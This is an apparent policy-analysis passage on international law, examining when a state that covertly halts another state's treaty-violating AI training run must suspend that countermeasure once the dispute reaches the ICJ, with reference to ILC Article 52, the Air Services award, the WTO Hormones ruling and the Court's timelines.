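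Deterrence also depends on being able to strike again. If A admits that it halted the run, B will search until it finds the hidden access, and A will have less to threaten B with next time. A therefore has a strategic reason to stay silent even when an admission would help end the breach. If A stays silent for that reason, it puts its future access ahead of B's compliance and will find it harder to convince a court that it wanted B to comply.

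## Suspension while a court has the dispute

Under Article 52(3), an injured state must suspend a lawful countermeasure once the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, even if the responsible state has not yet put everything right.

### Why both conditions must hold

Suppose A has halted B's training run and the dispute is before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). If B insists on continuing the run, A may keep up its countermeasure throughout the case. Under the text, A could even begin a countermeasure after the case had started. If B stops but no court has the case, A may continue until B makes reparation. The International Law Commission explains that a state could otherwise make itself immune from countermeasures by ending its breach, however serious the harm and however firmly it refused reparation.

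While B trains, A's injury grows every day, so A can't easily wait for a court to rule. Once B stops, the dispute is mostly about what B owes for the past, and A loses little by waiting for a court to settle it.

Either state may bring the case, so B can free itself from a countermeasure by stopping the run and applying to the Court, without first paying anything.

This rule helps an innocent state less. If B was only running a finished model for users, it had no breach to cease, and A's operation was unlawful from the start. But A will not accept that, and B would have to shut down lawful work to satisfy A. B would do better to ask the Court for an interim order requiring A to stop, which B can seek whether or not Article 52(3) applies.

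### What counts as a pending case

The ICJ is a permanent court, so a dispute is pending there as soon as a state files a case. If an arbitral tribunal is set up for a single dispute, the dispute is pending only once the tribunal's members are in place. Under the 1946 air agreement between France and the United States, appointing them could take three months, and during that time Article 52(3) would not have required either state to suspend countermeasures.

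The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a permanent court, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, order provisional measures in maritime disputes while the parties are setting up an arbitral tribunal. An AI treaty could give the ICJ the same role.

The Commission treats any third-party procedure that leads to a binding decision as a court, whatever its name, but excludes political bodies. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty, where governments would decide by consensus, resembles the Security Council more than a court, so a complaint to it would probably not trigger Article 52(3). A claim by B's company against A under an investment treaty would not trigger it either, because that case would not settle the dispute between the two states.

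The Commission also assumes that the court has jurisdiction and the power to order provisional measures. A can then ask the court for the protection it was trying to secure on its own, such as an order that B keep the run stopped, seal the partly trained model and make no copies. An order can replace a countermeasure only if B obeys it. In 2001 the ICJ held in *LaGrand* (Germany v. United States) that its provisional measures are binding.

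*Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, an article from the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, lists the tests A would have to meet to get its order. The Court must appear at first sight to have jurisdiction, the rights claimed must be plausible and connected to the measures requested, and there must be a risk of irreparable harm. A has a good argument about harm, since nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. To show that its claim is plausible, A would need some evidence of the run, though less than it would need to win the case.

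The Court sometimes refuses requests for provisional measures, as it did in April 2024 when Nicaragua sued Germany over Germany's support for Israel (American Society of International Law [ASIL], 2024). A refusal would not restore A's right to take countermeasures if B had really stopped, because Article 52(3) depends on whether the court is able to protect A, not on whether it decides to.

Jurisdiction can remain uncertain for years. In its case against Germany, Nicaragua relied on both states' general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction and on a clause in the Genocide Convention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. In September 2026, two and a half years after the case began, Germany was still urging the judges to dismiss it for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out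 Gaza genocide case* (2026).

The Commission does not say whether a countermeasure must stay suspended while the parties argue about jurisdiction. A sensible approach would be to borrow the test for provisional measures. If the court appears at first sight to have jurisdiction, it can order measures to protect A, so A should suspend its countermeasure. If B is the one contesting jurisdiction, it can hardly also insist that A suspend because a competent court is dealing with the dispute.

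### When bad faith revives the right

Article 52(4) removes the duty to suspend if the responsible state does not take part in the proceedings in good faith. The Commission has in mind a state that obstructs the creation of the tribunal, refuses to appear or defies a ruling. Ignoring an interim order also counts, even if the order is not formally binding.

The United States took no further part in the *Nicaragua* case after the Court ruled in 1984 that it had jurisdiction. A responsible state that did the same could not insist that countermeasures against it remain suspended.

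Delay is harder to judge. B does not act in bad faith by raising an honest objection to jurisdiction, and it is not to blame if the Court is slow. But if B asked for repeated extensions while refusing to let anyone inspect the data centre, A could fairly argue that B was using the proceedings to shield itself from countermeasures.

The exception matters because the ICJ cannot enforce its own orders. It may report non-compliance to the Security Council, but *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* describes this as rare. States have generally obeyed the Court's final judgments, but their record on provisional measures is much worse. If B defied an order and restarted the run, A could resume its countermeasure on two grounds. B would be acting in bad faith, and its breach would have resumed.

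### How the Air Services award differs

Under the *Air Services Agreement Case*, an injured state loses the right to start new countermeasures once a tribunal can protect it, even if the breach continues.

| Situation | Article 52(3) | Air Services award |
|---|---|---|
| The breach continues and a tribunal can act | The injured state may start new countermeasures and keep existing ones | It may not start new ones if the tribunal can protect it; existing ones continue unless the tribunal ends them |
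| The breach has ceased and a tribunal can act | It may not start new ones and must suspend existing ones | The same as when the breach continues |
| The breach has ceased but no tribunal can act yet | It may use countermeasures to obtain reparation | It may use countermeasures, but must do all it can to speed up an agreed arbitration |

Article 52(3) is therefore stricter than the award about existing countermeasures once the breach has ended, and more lenient about new ones while it continues. If A went to court before taking countermeasures and B carried on training, A could still halt the run under Article 52(3), but under the award it would have to rely on the judges if they could protect it.

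That proviso brings the two rules closer together when a breach does its damage quickly. A tribunal lacks "the necessary means" to prevent damage if it can issue an order only after the damage is done. A could argue that the award preserves its right to act until the Court reaches a decision.

### The Hormones dispute

The World Trade Organization has considered Article 52(3) in a dispute over beef. It had found the EU's ban on imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones unlawful, and in 1999 it authorised the United States and Canada to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. In 2003 the EU replaced the legislation with a directive that also contained an import ban, and declared that it now complied. When the United States and Canada continued to retaliate, the EU argued that they had to stop, citing the article's rule that states must suspend countermeasures when the breach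 has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal.

The WTO Appellate Body rejected the argument in 2008, holding that a state cannot end authorised retaliation by declaring its own compliance. If the parties disagree, the retaliation may continue until WTO proceedings establish that the state has complied in substance. The Appellate Body reasoned that retaliation would otherwise lose much of its power to induce compliance. It also pointed out that the EU could have started compliance proceedings itself.

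The Appellate Body relied on Article 53 of the ILC Articles, which ends countermeasures once the responsible state has complied with its obligations. It concluded that countermeasures may continue until that state has ceased its breach "by fully complying with its obligations".

This reasoning conflates Article 52(3) with Article 53. Article 53 already entitles a state that has ceased its breach and made full reparation to a permanent end to countermeasures, whether or not the dispute is before a court. If Article 52(3) also required full compliance, it would add nothing to Article 53. It is useful only if it covers a state that has stopped its breach but has not yet made full reparation.

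The result is easier to defend than the reasoning. An import ban was still in force, so the EU had not shown that its breach had ceased. The WTO also has its own rule on when retaliation must end, and such special rules take priority over the ILC Articles.

A can use the ruling to argue that B's word alone does not prove that training has stopped. It would be much harder to argue that A may keep the data centre offline until B has deleted the model and paid compensation. The United States and Canada acted on a finding of breach and an authorisation to retaliate, whereas A has only its own view that B broke the treaty. The Appellate Body also held that the retaliating states share responsibility for making sure retaliation ends on time and must take an active part in proceedings about it, so A would find it difficult to rely on the ruling while avoiding the Court.

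### When a paused training run counts as cessation

The treaty between A and B limits training, not chips, so B can end its breach and keep all 20,000 of them.

B's breach can also end while B keeps the partly trained model, because storing a model is not training it. The model is a product of the breach, and deleting it is a matter of reparation, which should restore the situation before the breach as far as possible. B could even use the unfinished model to serve users while the case is pending, since running a model is not training either. To prevent that, A would have to ask the Court to forbid any use of the model until judgment.

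A pause is enough only if it ends the run. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and can often restart from the latest copy within hours, so a run that has been idle for a week may not be over. B is in breach because it failed to prevent the run. The breach ends when B gives the company a binding order to stop and makes sure the company obeys. If B announces only that training is on hold during talks, it is still allowing the run. If the company then trained the same model further, the breach would resume immediately, because the run is already far above the cap.

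A halt that A imposes should not count as cessation. B could argue that it does, because nobody is training while A keeps the machines down and Article 52(3) does not specify who must end the breach. But then an effective strike on the run would lose its legal basis as soon as a case began. A would have to release the machines, and B could continue the run. For the breach to have ceased, B must have decided to stop, even if only under pressure.

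B should also expect to have to prove that it has stopped the run. A thermal satellite image showing cold chips would be good evidence, but B may want to use the chips for lawful work, and warm chips prove little either way. B could instead let inspectors examine the company's logs and seal the saved copies of the model. Sealing the copies would also reassure A that the company could not secretly resume the run, at least from those copies.

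### What A has to undo

As a countermeasure, A has temporarily stopped performing its obligation to leave B's computers alone. To suspend the countermeasure, A has to resume performing that obligation. Refraining from new attacks is not enough if the old ones are still having an effect.

A must therefore stop using its access to disrupt the data centre. It must also disable anything that would continue the disruption without its help, such as a program that corrupts each new job, and let B make repairs, which may require A to share information. If A encrypted the software that controls the machines, B can't restore them without the key, so A has not suspended its countermeasure until it hands the key over.

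Article 52(3) requires suspension "without undue delay", which the Commission reads as allowing limited time for the necessary arrangements. Under its stricter commentary on Article 53, countermeasures must end "forthwith" once the responsible state has fully complied. Removing hostile code from a working data centre takes longer than cancelling a flight ban, because careless removal could shut down the cooling or other customers' systems. A few days for careful work seems reasonable, but A may not use them to bargain over reparation or collect intelligence about the model. It also can't wait for the Court to grant provisional measures, because it must suspend once the breach has ceased and the case is pending.

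#### Whether dormant access may stay

A will probably want to leave its hidden route into the network in place but unused. It can argue that suspension is not termination. If B later defies the Court, A may resume its countermeasure, which it can't do without access. A state that unfreezes another's bank deposits likewise keeps the power to freeze them again. But that power is over banks on the state's own territory, while A's access is inside a data centre in B's territory.

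Whether the access is lawful depends on which view of sovereignty applies. For France and the African Union, unauthorised access is itself a breach. On that view, A was already in breach before it took any countermeasure. The countermeasure at most excused the access for a time, so A must give up the access when it suspends the countermeasure. On the effects-based view, access that has no effects breaks no rule, so A has nothing to suspend. A and B agree only that *disabling* computers violates sovereignty, which does not settle whether access alone does.

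On either view, A should remove a program that waits for training to restart and then shuts the machines down. Such a program is still operating while it waits, and it could wrongly stop the company from training a small model that the treaty allows. The Court might also order A to withdraw completely, and B may find A's access during repairs anyway.

#### Whether anyone can verify a secret suspension

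If A never admitted the disruption, B will notice only that its machines are working again. B can't tell whether A has suspended a countermeasure, lost its access or chosen to wait. Article 52(3) does not require A to announce the suspension, so A may have complied, but A could not prove it without admitting the operation. In court, A would have to admit the operation or hide a highly relevant fact from the judges. If the machines later failed for ordinary reasons, B might blame A, and A would have no record to use in its defense.

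An admitted suspension is easier to check, though failing to find an intruder doesn't prove that a network is clean. A could give B a list of everything it installed, but the list would expose A's methods and B couldn't tell whether it was complete. A neutral expert, which the ICJ can appoint under its Statute, could compare the list with the machines and report only the result. B can also rely less on A's word by wiping the machines and reinstalling their software from clean copies.

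### Why destroyed chips leave nothing to suspend

If A has burned out B's chips, A can't suspend the countermeasure as Article 52(3) requires. A can promise not to strike again, but B remains without its chips throughout the case, even if the judges find that B had broken no rule.

The reversibility rule in Article 49(3) therefore limits the damage and also keeps it possible to suspend a countermeasure. The International Law Commission based the rule on a provision in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must not do anything during the suspension that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force. Article 49(2) similarly limits countermeasures to not performing obligations "for the time being".

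A lawful countermeasure can have some permanent effects. The Commission gives the example of a state that, as a countermeasure, withholds a required notification of an activity. It can't usefully supply the notification after the activity is over. Similarly, A can't give back the weeks of training that B loses during a temporary halt. This lost time doesn't make the halt unlawful, because any halt causes delay.

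Deleting the partly trained model is harder to judge than destroying the chips, because A could demand the deletion from B as reparation. But if the Court later found the run lawful, B could recover the lost work only by repeating it. A could avoid this by encrypting the model instead and giving B the key when A had to suspend its countermeasures. If A feared that B would then resume training, it could ask the Court to order that a neutral party hold the key until judgment.

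### Which court could hear the case

A and B can go to the ICJ because their treaty has a clause that sends disputes to the Court. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny 2026) describes this as one of four ways in which states consent to the Court's jurisdiction. Two states can also agree to submit a particular dispute, a state can accept a case after another state has filed it, or each state may have made a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance.

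Seventy-five states had made such declarations by March 2026, according to ASIL's *International Law in Brief*. The United States, China and Russia are not among them. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* records that the United States gave notice in October 1985 that it was terminating its 1946 declaration. In 1972 the People's Republic of China told the UN that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's 1946 declaration. Russia does not appear on the list. France, the other permanent member of the Security Council without a declaration, ended its acceptance in 1974.

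These governments can still face cases under treaties that give the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes. Ukraine has sued Russia under the Genocide Convention, and Iran has sued the United States under a 1955 treaty of amity. But no such treaty limits AI training. If the United States accused China of stealing model weights, or China accused the United States of failing to control a dangerous system, the ICJ could hear the case only if both agreed or an existing treaty covered the dispute.

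Without a court, the duty to suspend would never arise, so the injured state could continue its countermeasure until the other state had stopped its wrongful act and made full reparation. This would help an injured state whose accusation is correct. But a wrongly accused state would have no judge to turn to, and would have to give in, retaliate or wait.

General declarations do not guarantee a quick hearing either. Of the 74 in force before Iceland joined, Penny counts 58 with at least one substantive reservation. Since August 2023, Canada has required six months' written notice before another state brings a case against it. It may also withdraw its declaration with immediate effect, so it could leave as soon as it received the notice. Penny concludes that Canada's acceptance is now compulsory in name only, and thinks the same is probably true of the British declaration. Reservations are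 also reciprocal, so a state that Canada sued could object that Canada had not given it six months' notice.

Iceland's declaration, which took effect on 26 February 2026, is much more open. It requires no notice period, and its only subject-matter limits concern the law of the sea, according to the text in the United Nations' *Iceland* (2026) notification. Any other state with a suitable declaration could bring an AI dispute against Iceland immediately.

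### The Court's timetable and the training run

The ICJ can order provisional measures within weeks in urgent cases. South Africa filed its case against Israel on 29 December 2023, and the Court ordered measures 28 days later, on 26 January 2024, according to the ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2024). Opinio Juris' *I Did the Math! (Provisional Measures and the ICJ)* (2022) covers 15 provisional measures hearings in cases that were pending or had ended since 2015. The time between request and hearing ranged from 7 days, in a case about a death sentence, to about 54 days, and was 8 days in Ukraine's 2022 case against Russia. The judges then need more time to write an order.

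Judgments take far longer. In November 2019, The Gambia sued Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, and *Gambia v. Myanmar* (Cohen and Shany, 2026), an analysis of the Court's judgment, appeared seven years later.

B's run takes about 145 days. Suppose A sends its demand on day 40, waits five days for an answer and then applies to the Court without attacking the data centre.

| Day | Event | Share of the run completed |
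|---|---|---|
| 2 | The run passes the treaty limit | 1% |
| 40 | A sends its demand | 28% |
| 45 | A files its case and requests provisional measures | 31% |
| 73 | The Court issues an order, if it takes 28 days | 50% |
| 99 | The Court holds its hearing, if it takes 54 days | 68% |
| 145 | The run ends | 100% |
| About 2,600 | The Court gives judgment, if it takes seven years | 100% |

At the pace of the South African case, an order would come when the run was half finished. By then, B would have performed about 1.9 × 10^25 operations since A applied, or 19 times the treaty limit. The order would still be useful because it could stop the remaining 72 days of training. If the treaty required six months' notice before a case, as Canada's declaration does, the run would be over before A could file. If it provided for arbitration on the timetable of the 1946 air agreement, the tribunal might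 have all its members around day 135.

A could ask the Court to move faster. In *LaGrand*, the judges issued an order the day after Germany applied, because the United States was about to execute a German national. The United States executed him anyway. The judges would be less likely to act that quickly over a training run, since they would want to hear B before accepting that the run existed.

These delays support the rule in Article 52(3) that countermeasures may continue as long as the breach does. If A had to rely on the Court from the day it filed, B would gain four weeks of training even if everything went well for A.

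The gap before a court order is more troublesome once B has ordered the company to stop. Suppose A halts the run on day 45, and on day 50 B gives that order and files a case itself. A must now restore the data centre within days, although the Court may not issue an order until about day 78. If the company secretly restarted during those four weeks, it could complete up to a fifth of the run. A would be entitled to resume its countermeasure, but it would first have to discover the restart and might no longer have access. A should therefore request provisional measures immediately. It can also ask the Court's president to use the power, available before any hearing, to call on both states to do nothing that would make a later order useless.

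Once an order is in place, A's countermeasure could remain suspended for the seven years the Court might take to reach judgment. B could complete 17 runs of this length in that time if it were free to train. A state can withdraw a trade concession again after seven years, but A's hidden access is unlikely to last that long because B will have replaced the chips and rebuilt the network. Suspending a covert operation of this kind will therefore usually end it permanently.
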